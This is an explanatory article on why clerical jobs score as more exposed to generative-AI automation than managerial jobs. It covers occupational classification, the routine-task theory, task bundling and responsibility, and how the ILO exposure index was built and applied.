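# Why clerical work is more exposed to automation than managerial work, and how far the pattern holds in developing countries

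## What does it mean to say that exposure falls with seniority?

Economists who study automation usually break a job into its tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. By this method, clerical work tends to look easier to automate than managerial work. This difference is the clerical-managerial gradient, or simply the gradient. Recent studies mostly concern generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request, and most describe the United States. "Exposure", "manager" and "senior" have narrower meanings in this research than in ordinary speech, and much confusion about the gradient comes from reading them loosely.

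### Two jobs in one office

An invoice clerk at a forty-person firm that sells building materials might start the morning with the previous day's deliveries. She checks the figures and codes on each document, enters them in the accounting software, works out what each customer owes, and sends the bills and account statements. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, lists much the same duties for her occupation in the text on World Of Taxonomy's *Accounting and Bookkeeping Clerks*. In the afternoon she files documents, updates customers' credit histories and chases unpaid bills. Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Occupation Group 4311.1 Billing Clerk* includes these tasks among the occupation's skills.

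The office manager assigns work to the clerks, reviews it, draws up their schedules, trains new people and writes progress reports, as in the task list in TUCareers' *3341-Office supervisors*. He also handles correspondence, designs the filing system, approves requests for supplies and answers to a more senior manager. His work overlaps with the clerks' work, and Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Occupation Group 3341.8 Office Manager* lists "perform clerical duties" among the job's essential skills.

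### Exposure, automation and augmentation

Exposure is the extent to which a technology could perform or change a job's tasks. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), the ILO's worldwide study, starts from the economist David Autor's description of a job as a "bundle of tasks". A researcher lists the tasks, judges whether the technology could do each one, and combines the judgements into a score for the occupation.

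Suppose the invoice clerk and the office manager each have eight tasks, and software could do six of the clerk's and three of the manager's. Both jobs are exposed. The clerk's job has automation potential, meaning that the technology could do most of the tasks in the worker's place. The manager's job has augmentation potential, meaning that the technology could do some tasks while he keeps the rest and perhaps gets more done.

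Counting tasks is a crude measure because tasks take up different amounts of time. If the clerk's two remaining tasks, arguing with customers over disputed bills and tracing missing deliveries, fill half her week, then the other six make up only half her job. Gmyrek and colleagues note that whether automating a task automates the job depends on how important the task is to the occupation. Automation and augmentation differ by degree, and each research team has to choose where to draw the line between them.

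None of these terms is a forecast of job loss. In their research review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that the usual measures capture technical feasibility but leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. For example, the building-materials firm might find that the software costs more than the clerk, or its customers might insist on paper.

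Adoption does not by itself determine how employment changes. If the firm processes invoices more cheaply and cuts its prices, it may sell more and have more invoices to process. Customers may spend the money they save in other industries, which may then hire more people. New tasks may also appear, such as checking the software's mistakes. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the effect on employment depends on how much work the technology automates, how far the productivity gains raise demand, and how many new tasks emerge. An exposure figure measures only part of the first factor, the amount of work automated.

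Augmentation may be better for workers than automation, but it doesn't always raise their pay. A tool that takes over the less expert part of a job can raise the wages of the specialists who do the rest. A tool that lets less experienced people do the expert part widens the pool of applicants and can push wages down. If software drafts the schedules and reports that an office manager took years to learn to write, his employer can replace him with someone who will work for lower pay. Workers in less exposed occupations can also be affected, since people who leave a heavily affected occupation look for work in neighbouring ones.

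Gmyrek and colleagues expect most exposed jobs to change rather than disappear, because most occupations include tasks that need a person. That judgement, like the exposure scores, reflects what software could do at the time. The ILO revised its 2023 index in 2025, partly because the technology had improved.

### Where clerks and managers sit in the statistics

To compare occupations across countries, most international studies use ISCO-08, the 2008 edition of the ILO's International Standard Classification of Occupations. Each extra digit in a code narrows the group. The invoice clerk belongs to major group 4 (clerical support workers), then to group 43 (numerical and material recording clerks), and at the finest level to 4311 (accounting and bookkeeping clerks).

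ISCO-08 has nine civilian major groups and a tenth, numbered 0, for the armed forces. The descriptions below condense those in the copy of ISCO-08 that the World Health Organization publishes for use in health software. The skill levels, which run from 1 to 4, come from *Options and Possibilities for the Future Revision of the International Standard Classification* (Hunter, 2017), a paper by an ILO statistician.

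| Major group | Typical work | Skill level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Managers | Plan, direct and coordinate organisations or units within them | 3 and 4 |
| 2 Professionals | Extend, apply or teach scientific and artistic knowledge | 4 |
| 3 Technicians and associate professionals | Carry out technical tasks in research, operations and regulation | 3 |
| 4 Clerical support workers | Record, organise, compute and retrieve information | 2 |
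| 5 Service and sales workers | Provide personal and protective services, sell goods | 2 |
| 6 Skilled agricultural, forestry and fishery workers | Grow crops, raise animals, fish, tend forests | 2 |
| 7 Craft and related trades workers | Construct buildings, work metal, repair machinery | 2 |
| 8 Plant and machine operators, and assemblers | Run machinery, drive vehicles, assemble products | 2 |
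| 9 Elementary occupations | Do simple and routine tasks, often physical ones | 1 |

Groups 4 to 8 in ISCO-08 all share skill level 2, so the group numbers 1 to 9 are not a ranking. Level 2 ranges from the first stage of secondary school to vocational courses taken after secondary school, and it includes invoice clerks, bricklayers and bus drivers. Hunter considers this breadth one of the classification's main defects. According to *Numerical and material recording clerks*, a page from Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, the first stage of secondary school is usually enough for invoice clerks and similar clerks.

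Occupational classifications treat office managers as supervisors rather than managers. According to ESCO's *International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO)*, each occupation in the European Commission's catalogue corresponds to exactly one ISCO-08 code. The code for "office manager" is 3341, office supervisors, in major group 3. The American classification is similar, with the title listed in O*NET OnLine's *First-Line Supervisors of Office and Administrative Support Workers*.

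The supervisor's boss, the administrative services manager, does belong to major group 1. Her tasks, in the ILO text on World Of Taxonomy, include establishing and controlling budgets, directing daily operations and overseeing the selection of staff. A study that compares clerks with managers is therefore comparing the invoice clerk with her or with the firm's director, and the man who supervises the clerk every day is in neither group.

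### Who counts as a manager

The ILO's test, which appears in World Of Taxonomy's *1 Managers*, distinguishes managers from supervisors by their responsibility. Both may plan, organise and control other people's work, but managers usually also make decisions about the direction of the business, budgets, and hiring and dismissal. A supervisor may advise on these decisions but has no authority to make them. A manager need not hold all of these powers, as long as they have overall responsibility for the operations of an organisational unit, however small.

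The line is harder to draw in small businesses. A person who runs a small shop is classed as a shopkeeper (unit group 5221, in major group 5) if managing and supervising staff is not a significant part of the work. If it is a significant and frequent part, she belongs in unit group 1420, retail and wholesale trade managers, according to the ILO text on World Of Taxonomy. So a grocer whose daughter helps on Saturdays is a sales worker, while a grocer who spends much of the day hiring, training and directing five assistants is a manager, with the same code as the managers of supermarkets and department stores. The same rule covers bars and cafés, whose owners often count as waiters, bartenders or cooks.

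So major group 1 runs from the company director to the owner of a small shop, provided the shop has staff who need managing. The ILO requires only skill level 3 for managers of shops, hotels and restaurants, compared with level 4 for other managers, and Hunter reports concern that even there the large and small establishments are too different to share a group. Applying the rule also requires judging how someone spends her day. An interviewer who hears only "I have a shop" could code the speaker as a manager or not, which matters most in countries where many people run shops.

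### Two senses of seniority

"Seniority" can mean occupational level, which is an occupation's place in the hierarchy, with clerks below professionals and managers. It can also mean rank within an occupation, which is how experienced or highly placed someone is among people who do the same job. A trainee invoice clerk and one with twenty years' experience have the same occupational level but different ranks.

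Most of the evidence compares occupations at different levels rather than junior and senior workers within an occupation, largely because of how statistics classify workers. A survey that records only occupation cannot separate a trainee accounting clerk from a veteran, since both have the ISCO-08 code 4311. Even promotion to supervisor may not change a worker's code. ISCO-08 has six unit groups for supervisors whose tasks differ from those of the people they supervise, and Hunter notes that all other supervisors share a code with the most skilled occupation they supervise.

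A finding that managers are less exposed than clerks does not show whether senior clerks are less exposed than junior ones. Software might take over the simple tasks that firms give to beginners, or it might give beginners the know-how of more experienced colleagues and make experience worth less. Distinguishing these effects requires other data, such as payroll records, or experiments in which novices and veterans do the same task with and without the software. Researchers often have to use age as a proxy for rank. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, for example, describe American evidence in which employees aged 22 to 25 are treated as junior. Age is a rough proxy, since people also start new occupations later in life.

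### Work in a low-income country

The World Bank sorts countries by income per person into low-, lower-middle-, upper-middle- and high-income groups. In a typical low-income country, few firms have an invoice clerk, an office manager and an administrative services manager. Most people farm, and most work for themselves or their families rather than for a wage. Farmers belong to major group 6 whether they sell their crops or mainly feed their own households, while the labourers they hire belong to group 9. People in towns work as shopkeepers, market traders, drivers, builders and domestic workers, and a smaller number hold salaried posts, many of them in government.

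Much of this work is informal, which the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* defines as lacking adequate cover from social security, legal protection or workplace safety measures. Informal workers held 57.9% of the world's jobs in 2025, according to the Division's *Decent work and economic growth*, and nearly nine in ten in sub-Saharan Africa and in the least developed countries (a UN list that partly overlaps with the World Bank's low-income group). Informal work is different from self-employment. A clerk whom a trader pays in cash, with no contract, is an informal employee, while a registered shop owner who pays into a pension scheme is self-employed and formal.

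UN News (2026) reports ILO projections for the year of around 2.1 billion informal workers and nearly 300 million workers living on less than $3 a day. It also reports that jobs are projected to grow by 3.1% in low-income countries and 0.5% in upper-middle-income ones. Growth of 3.1% makes it harder to say whether an occupation is shrinking, because its share of employment can fall while its number of workers rises. This would happen to clerks if their number grew by 1% in a year when total employment grew by 3.1%.

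In such an economy, clerks and managers each make up no more than a few percent of workers, whereas in high-income countries the two together make up well over 10%. This is one reason Gmyrek and colleagues count 11% of jobs in low-income countries as exposed to generative AI, but 34% in high-income countries. Occupation figures for the poorest countries are somewhat uncertain, because labour force surveys there can be years apart and the ILO fills the gaps with a statistical model. The 1991 to 2022 series in DBnomics' *Employment by sex and occupation* (2023) are estimates of this kind.

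Businesses without clerks still have clerical tasks. The ILO's list of tasks for shopkeepers includes setting prices, taking inventory and dealing with returned goods, so a self-employed grocer does in her notebook some of the work that the building-materials firm pays a clerk to do. Software could do part of that work for her too, but that part would count towards the exposure of a sales occupation, whose tasks are mostly selling.

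### What remains to be explained

The claim that exposure falls with seniority therefore combines several smaller claims. It implies that clerks' tasks are easier to automate than managers' tasks, though the reason is not obvious, since both work mainly with information. The size of the gap also depends on the index. Some researchers measure whether a technology could replace a worker, while others measure whether it affects the work at all, and managers' ranking may change with the measure used.

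Whether the gap exists in poorer countries, and how many workers it affects if it does, are separate questions. The same job title may cover different work in different countries, which Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler examine using surveys of what people do in their jobs. Low wages and bad internet connections might delay automation even where it is technically feasible, and employment records might by now show whether clerical jobs have begun to disappear. Comparing a trainee clerk with a colleague who has twenty years' experience also requires separate evidence.

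## Why is clerical work easier to automate than managerial work?

The oldest explanation is that clerks follow rules and managers use judgement. It accounts well for how computers changed office work up to the end of the 1990s. Software can now do much work for which nobody has written down the rules, so economists also look at how easily someone can check the work, how closely a job's tasks depend on one another, and who is responsible for the result.

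### Tasks that follow rules

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) reasoned that a computer carries out stored instructions on symbols and needs an instruction for every situation that can arise. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Working out what a customer owes is routine because a programmer can write down every step, whereas persuading the customer to pay on time is not, because people do it without being able to state the rules they follow. Autor, Levy and Murnane quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell" to make this point.

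A non-routine task can be easy for a person. "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) gives examples such as driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

They measured five types of task. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor's *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011) has the same five in its index, which many later studies use. The examples in the second column and the expected effects come from the 2003 study. The last column applies the types to the building-materials firm.

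| Task type | Examples | Expected effect of computers | At the building-materials firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation | Replace workers | Entering deliveries, working out bills |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace workers | Packing standard orders |
| Non-routine analytical | Medical diagnosis, testing hypotheses | Make workers more productive | Planning next year's budget |
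| Non-routine interpersonal | Persuading, managing others | Make workers more productive | Training and supervising clerks |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect either way | Delivering to building sites |

The invoice clerk spends her morning almost entirely on routine cognitive tasks, while the administrative services manager spends most of her time on analytical and interpersonal ones.

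A small model shows why the same computer can hurt the clerk and help the manager. Autor and colleagues write a firm's output as

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is non-routine labour, and β is the share of output that goes to non-routine workers. Computers and routine workers are interchangeable in this equation, so routine workers cannot earn more per unit of work than a computer costs. Suppose β is one half and the price of computing falls by 10%. The wage for routine work also falls by 10%. Firms buy more computing, which makes each non-routine worker more productive, and the wage for non-routine work rises by about 11%. Some clerks then find that other work pays better, and they leave.

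American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this theory. Industries that relied heavily on routine tasks in 1960 took up computers faster. A difference of 10 percentage points in two industries' routine share corresponded to an estimated difference of about 13 points in the share of their staff using a computer in 1997. Autor and colleagues also ranked jobs on each type of task, on a scale where the 1960 average is 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points, while the average for interpersonal tasks rose by 11.5. Routine cognitive work had been growing in the 1960s, before computers spread, so its later decline supports the theory. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, office technology increased the demand for clerks because the machines of the time could not process information themselves.

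In Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 model, each task goes to whichever workers or machines can do it most cheaply, and machines take over more tasks as they improve. Those tasks do not have to be routine, but routine tasks were the ones that machines of the period could do cheaply. The explanation that clerical work is easier to automate because it follows rules therefore depends on the state of technology, which can change. Autor and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that non-routine mental work did not "(yet)" lend itself to computers.

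The same caution applies to interpersonal work. Deming (2015) argued that dealing with people depends on tacit knowledge. His evidence that machines lacked this knowledge was their repeated failure in the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a human in a five-minute conversation. Chatbots now hold much longer conversations, so this evidence no longer holds.

### Records in, checkable results out

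Billing is also easy to automate because the work arrives as records of quantities, codes and prices, which software can use as they are. An office manager learns of a quarrel between two clerks through complaints, silences and hearsay, and has to find out what happened before he can act. Autor and colleagues, drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, noted that a machine needs less flexibility when its surroundings are tightly controlled. They had manual work in mind, but a standard invoice form helps software in much the same way.

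Billing errors are also noticed quickly. If the software gets an invoice wrong, the total does not match the delivery note, or the customer calls. By contrast, it may take years to learn whether a manager was right to open a second warehouse, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Easy checking matters because AI makes mistakes, and someone has to find them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a formal model in which, for many steps, checking the AI's output takes less time than doing the work. In the model, when AI performs several steps in a row, the worker needs only enough skill to check the final output. If software reads the delivery note, codes the goods and works out the bill, the clerk has to check only the bill.

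Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, has an equation for what happens when output grows. Let m be the share of checking that a machine can do, V the amount of checking that the staff have time for, κ the human effort that each item takes, and G the number of items. The share of items that get a check is

m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

up to a maximum of 1. With m at 0.2 and enough staff to cover half of the human checking, the firm checks 60% of its output. If AI doubles the output and the staff stay the same, the share falls to 40%. If m is 1, which is nearly true of the arithmetic on an invoice, the share stays at 100% however many invoices the software produces. A firm can therefore expand automated billing almost without limit, but AI-written proposals for new warehouses would soon pile up on the director's desk.

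Clerical tasks also tend to be self-contained. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, suggests that discrete tasks may be easier to automate fully than tasks tied to other activities, and that tasks that depend on cultural or situational cues are less likely to be handed entirely to AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use similar criteria to classify tasks as simple or complex: the knowledge they need, the clarity of the goal, their dependence on other tasks and the context they require. Over 70% of the experiments they reviewed concerned simple tasks, so most of the measured productivity gains from AI come from work more like a clerk's than a manager's.

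This evidence is indirect, and ease of checking distinguishes tasks better than occupations. For example, an office manager's staff rota is easy to check against opening hours and contracts, while a clerk's handling of an angry customer is hard to check.

### Hard tasks bundled with easy ones

A job can survive even if several of its tasks are automated. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which displaced telephone operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists spend the time saved on research, so demand for them may fall only slightly or even rise.

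Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measure this with two numbers for each job. The first is the mean exposure of its tasks, and the second is concentration, the extent to which the exposure falls on a few tasks, calculated as the average squared distance from the mean. For example, a telemarketer and a sales manager might each have four equally important tasks. The telemarketer's tasks all have an exposure score of 0.4, while the manager's score 0.8 for forecasting and sales reports and zero for coaching staff and negotiating with large customers. Mean exposure is 0.4 in both jobs, but concentration is 0 for the telemarketer and 0.16 for the manager. The manager can move his time to coaching and negotiation, but the telemarketer has no less exposed task to move to.

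To measure what firms used AI for, the researchers searched about 58 million LinkedIn profiles for people who had built AI applications for publicly traded employers, mainly between 2014 and 2023. They used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI from the job descriptions, then matched these by similarity of wording to the roughly 20,000 tasks in O*NET, the American government's database of occupations.

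Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not can mislead, because thriving firms may both adopt AI and hire more people. Hampole and colleagues therefore predicted each firm's AI adoption from the universities where it had recruited in 2005–2009. If those universities later produced many AI specialists, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. The researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's mean exposure cut its employment within the firm by about 14.5% over five years, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of that exposure raised it by about 7.5%. AI adoption also made firms grow and hire, which offset part of the losses.

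This supports the bundling theory in general. Whether the theory explains the gradient depends on how clerks and managers compare. The study reports the percentage effect of AI on each group's employment over five years, relative to the average occupation.

| Source of the effect | Management | Office and administrative support |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | −2.14 | +3.10 |
| Concentration | +1.42 | −2.50 |
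| AI use by the employer | +0.91 | +0.43 |
| Total | +0.20 | +1.03 |

Managers' jobs were more exposed than office workers' in these years, so the usual pattern was reversed on this measure. The concentration of exposure in a few tasks offset about two-thirds of managers' losses. The most common AI applications at the time provided business analysis and forecasts, which heavily affected management and finance. Hampole and colleagues expect generative AI to affect different tasks, so the result does not show whether managers are still more exposed. American statistics also group office supervisors with the clerks they supervise.

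Bundling does not always favour the higher-level job. For AI that handles customers, sales managers and telemarketers have similar mean exposure in the data, but the managers' exposure is more concentrated, as in the invented example. For AI that models financial risk, however, financial managers have both higher and broader exposure than brokerage clerks, and the model implies that they lose more.

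A firm can also split up the tasks bundled into a job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarizes work by Garicano, Li and Wu, who find that AI can pull a task out of a loosely tied bundle and leave a narrower job, while a bundle whose tasks strongly support one another stays whole. A firm can divide a process with n steps into jobs in 2^(n−1) ways. If a billing process consists of matching deliveries to orders, working out the bill and settling disputes, the firm has four options. It could give all three steps to one person, split off the matching, split off the disputes, or employ a person for each.

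In the model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, AI gives firms reasons both to merge steps into one job and to split them between workers. A broad job wastes skill, because someone who can settle disputes also spends time on arithmetic. If AI shortens the arithmetic, less skill is wasted and the firm has a reason to merge the steps. But when AI reduces the skill that jobs require, splitting also becomes cheaper, because the workers who stand idle during hand-offs are paid less. If the building-materials firm splits the process and passes disputes to its sales staff, the remaining billing work needs hardly anyone. A firm could split a manager's job in the same way, by automating the reports and rotas and giving the coaching to a senior clerk.

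### Someone has to answer for the decision

When the firm's director signs a budget or dismisses an employee, owners, courts and the employee know whom to hold responsible. Gan builds this into a model by dividing work into execution and evaluation. Execution produces something, such as a draft, a calculation or a completed form. Evaluation means judging whether the result is correct and fit for use. The model assumes that a fraction r of evaluation work stays human however good AI becomes, on the grounds that firms cannot fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of a judgement. The human labour that a job needs is then

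H = e × s + (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of execution in the job and s is the human labour that each unit of execution still takes. With s at 1 and r at 0.5, a 10% fall in s cuts the labour needed by 7.5% in a job that is 60% execution, and by 5.7% in a job that is 40% execution.

Whether a job involves evaluation is separate from whether it is routine. Proofreaders and accountants evaluate by fairly fixed rules, while a floral designer makes things without such rules. Some clerical workers also evaluate, including proofreaders, whom ISCO-08 classes as clerical. But an invoice clerk mostly carries out tasks, while her managers mostly decide whether work is good enough.

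Gan measured the distinction by having a language model score all 19,265 task statements in O*NET. In a sample of 200, its scores correlated 0.81 with the average of four human coders, although the coders differed from one another by about 24 points on a 100-point scale. American white-collar occupations that involve more execution grew more slowly in every period examined since 2012. Those that O*NET rates high on evaluation, a category that includes monitoring, coaching and guiding subordinates, grew faster between 2019 and 2025.

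These trends match the theory's predictions, but they do not show that responsibility caused them. The execution gap did not widen significantly after generative AI arrived in 2022, and it lies mostly between broad families of occupations, which differ in many other ways. Gan assumes the fraction r without testing it and gives it the same value in every occupation. If responsibility protects managers in particular, r should be higher for them than for clerks, but employment figures cannot show whether it is.

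Trust is a related barrier to automation, because some people want to deal with a person however capable the software is. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a group of jobs in which judgement, trust, empathy or persuasion remains central and AI only assists. It also describes firms that roll back automation when quality or customer experience falls too low. Such reversals could also protect clerks who deal with the public.

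### What is left of the routine-task theory

The routine-task theory is still the usual starting point. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) opens with the 2003 argument that a technology's effect depends on which kind of work it performs. The theory singled out routine tasks because a programmer had to write the rules. Generative AI, however, learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules.

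AI agents, meaning software that carries out work in many steps on its own, can now do some work that can't be reduced to a written procedure. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, few of which could be done by following a written procedure. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

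In Gan's data, too, the share of a white-collar occupation's tasks that a leading language model could do in 2026 has almost no correlation (−0.07) with how routine the occupation is. Routineness may still matter for ordinary software, which is cheap and predictable and could have taken over much of the invoice clerk's work decades ago. But it no longer explains why AI would do a clerk's work more readily than a manager's.

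But the index does not show that AI could replace managers. Each project starts with a brief and ends with a product that the client can inspect and decide whether to use. Someone has already separated the work from the rest of a job and kept the responsibility. A rising score therefore weakens the routine-task theory but not the arguments from bundling and responsibility.

### A lasting barrier or a delay?

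Software already does some of what managers do. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms use it to assign jobs, monitor workers and rate them, a practice known as algorithmic management. Hampole and colleagues found that the tasks most exposed to AI at JPMorgan Chase and Walmart include sales managers' monitoring of customer preferences to decide where to direct sales efforts, and purchasing managers' assessment of the future supply of materials. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that AI has shifted people's time in software development from project management and coordination towards technical work. They also report that traditional companies often change their organisation very little, even when individual workers become more productive.

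The argument that the barrier will last is that these systems mostly prepare or carry out decisions for which a person or company remains answerable. As AI gets better at both the clerk's tasks and the manager's, the remaining difference between the two jobs is the part that AI may not take over, which is larger in the manager's job. The argument that the barrier will only delay automation is that this part could shrink too. Gan's equation can illustrate the disagreement by comparing the human labour each job needs as AI improves, using invented figures of 80% execution for the clerk's job and 30% for the manager's.

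| | Clerk | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (s = 1, r = 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| AI takes over most execution (s = 0.2, r = 0.5) | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| AI also takes over most evaluation (s = 0.2, r = 0.1) | 0.18 | 0.13 |

When AI takes over execution alone, the clerk's job loses 71% of its labour and the manager's loses 37%. When AI also takes over evaluation, each job loses 80% in total. The model holds r fixed, so it cannot predict whether AI will take over evaluation.

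Responsibility also protects managers as a group less than it protects any one manager. The law may require a person to answer for a dismissal, but it seldom requires that person to have done the preparation. If software monitors the staff, drafts the appraisals and proposes the rota, one manager can sign for work that used to occupy three, and an employer could cut the other two jobs if the software costs less. The number of management jobs would then fall, even though each remaining job still combined the same tasks.

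The argument for delay is therefore stronger for scheduling, monitoring and reporting than for hiring, dismissal and budgets. Software can already do much of the scheduling and monitoring, and firms can separate these tasks from the rest of a manager's job. Automating hiring, dismissal and budgets depends on whether courts, owners and employees come to accept decisions that no person has examined, and better software alone will not make them do so.

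## How are clerks and managers scored, and how far apart are they?

The arguments about rules, checking, bundling and responsibility suggest that clerks are more exposed than managers, and the ILO's index measures by how much. The index suits comparisons between rich and poor countries because it covers the tasks in ISCO-08, and countries with their own classifications can convert their codes to ISCO-08. The ILO published the index in 2023 and rebuilt it in 2025. Clerks score highest in both versions, but their lead over managers is much smaller in the newer one.

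### The 2023 index

The ISCO-08 documentation lists between 4 and 14 tasks for each civilian occupation, 3,123 in all. Gmyrek and colleagues sent each task separately, with its occupation code, to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable language model at the time. They asked it to score how far GPT technology could automate the task, from 0 to 1, and to briefly justify the score. They classed scores below 0.25 as very low exposure, 0.25 to 0.5 as low, 0.5 to 0.75 as medium and above 0.75 as high.

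By these scores, 24% of clerical tasks were highly exposed and another 58% were moderately exposed. In each of the other major groups, 1% to 4% of tasks were highly exposed and at most 25% were moderately exposed. Most managerial occupations had some tasks that scored above 0.5 and more that scored below it.

To test how stable the scores were, the researchers had GPT-4 score five randomly chosen tasks 100 times each. Cutting and washing hair averaged 0.06 and checking payment records 0.73. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, never exceeded 0.05. The scores were consistent, but they could still be wrong. GPT-4 gave 0.80 to photocopying and faxing documents and to addressing envelopes by hand, although somebody has to handle the paper.

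GPT-4's scores also depended on how a task was worded. It gave 0.25 to the ILO's description of primary school teachers planning and conducting concerts, sports and excursions, but 0.55 to a similar task from a list it had written itself, working with colleagues to organise events. GPT-4's own descriptions were vaguer and generally got higher scores. Gmyrek and colleagues based the index on the ILO's descriptions.

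They regard the 2023 scores as an upper bound. GPT-4's training text almost certainly included earlier studies of automation, and they expected its scores to be similarly optimistic. This is a particular problem for the gap between clerks and managers, because economists had for decades described clerical work as easy to automate, and GPT-4's high scores for clerks may partly repeat those descriptions.

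### The 2025 index

For the new version, Gmyrek and colleagues started from Poland's national classification, which has 2,541 occupations and 29,753 tasks, nearly ten times as many tasks as ISCO-08. Three language models from late 2024 scored every task. All three gave clerical work the most high scores, but their scores for other groups differed. Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 put most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6, while the two OpenAI models used more of the scale. The researchers had no good way to choose between the models, so they sought human input.

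The researchers drew a sample of 2,861 tasks, including 334 managerial and 256 clerical ones, and surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland. Each person used a slider to rate how far generative AI could automate 35 tasks from their own major occupational group. After removing "don't know" answers and the people who gave mostly those, the researchers had 52,558 ratings.

Labour market specialists from the ILO and Polish institutions then reviewed 608 of the tasks and corrected the scores they disagreed with. They cut the workers' average score for welding from 0.43 to 0.05, because software that produces text and images cannot weld, and raised the score for estimating a household budget from 0.37 to 0.64. Two language models compared the workers' and experts' scores for each task and proposed a final one. The researchers told the models that the workers had practical knowledge and the experts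 had theoretical knowledge, so that the models would not automatically favour the experts' scores. The final scores for welding and the household budget were the same as the experts'. The models then adjusted the scores of the other 2,253 tasks in line with similar tasks the experts had reviewed.

This produced a bank of scored examples. To score each ISCO-08 task, the researchers showed a language model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring examples from this bank, along with the 30 closest in meaning to the task. On examples held back as a test, the model's scores were off by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. The researchers also reviewed by hand 364 tasks whose scores had changed by more than a quarter since 2023, and discussed 64 of them as a group until they agreed.

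The published occupation scores are averages over the ISCO-08 tasks, so the Polish tasks affect them only as examples. The researchers also calculated scores from the full Polish list, and these correlated 0.92 with the published ones, so the choice of task list matters little to the ranking of occupations. But both versions rely on the same bank of examples, so comparing them cannot reveal errors in the bank.

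### From task scores to levels

Each occupation gets a mean (μ) and a standard deviation (σ) of its task scores. A high mean with a small spread points to automation potential, and a low mean with a large spread points to augmentation potential. This expresses the bundling argument in numbers. The concentration measure of Hampole and colleagues is the same kind of quantity as σ².

In 2023, the ILO classed an occupation as having automation potential if its mean score was above 0.6 and the mean minus one standard deviation was above 0.5. An occupation had augmentation potential if its mean was below 0.4 and the mean plus one standard deviation was above 0.5. The ILO called the large group between these "the big unknown". The 2025 index instead has four levels of exposure, plus two classes for jobs with little or no exposure.

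| Class | Mean (μ) | Mean and spread combined |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 0.6 or more | μ − σ is at least 0.5 |
| Level 3 | 0.5 to just under 0.6 | μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Level 2 | 0.4 to just under 0.5 | μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Level 1 | Under 0.4 | μ + σ is at least 0.5 |
| Minimal exposure | Under 0.5 | μ + σ is above 0.4 but under 0.5 |
| Not exposed | Under 0.4 | μ + σ is 0.4 or less |

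The ILO calls the levels "gradients", a term unrelated to the clerical-managerial gradient. Level 4 is close to the 2023 category of automation potential. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, describe levels 1 and 2 as leaning towards augmentation.

Four people at the building-materials firm show how the rules work, using the ILO's published scores for their occupations.

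| Person | ISCO-08 occupation | Mean | Standard deviation | Calculation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice clerk | 4311 Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.64 − 0.07 = 0.57 | Level 4 |
| Office manager | 3341 Office supervisors | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.43 + 0.11 = 0.54 | Level 2 |
| Administrative services manager | 1219 Other business services and administration managers | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.42 + 0.10 = 0.52 | Level 2 |
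| Director | 1120 Managing directors and chief executives | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.38 + 0.06 = 0.44 | Minimal exposure |

An invoice clerk's tasks score above 0.6 on average, and a task one standard deviation below that mean still scores 0.57. An administrative services manager's tasks average 0.42, which is 0.22 lower than the clerk's. A task one standard deviation above the manager's mean scores 0.52, so software could do a good part of some of the manager's work.

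Most of the fall in exposure happens at the first promotion, from clerk to supervisor. The office manager who supervises the clerk scores 0.21 lower than the clerk. The office manager's boss scores only 0.01 lower than the office manager, and the director scores another 0.04 lower. Comparisons of major groups 4 and 1 leave out the supervisor, so they don't show where the drop occurs.

The levels can mislead when two occupations are close to a boundary. Finance managers and hotel managers both have a mean of 0.37, but finance managers are classed as having minimal exposure (σ = 0.04) and hotel managers are in level 1 (σ = 0.13). General office clerks, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, barely meet both tests for level 4. Singulariki's *The GenAI exposure gradient*, a web page that presents the ILO's data, gives their mean as 0.59, which would place them in level 3.

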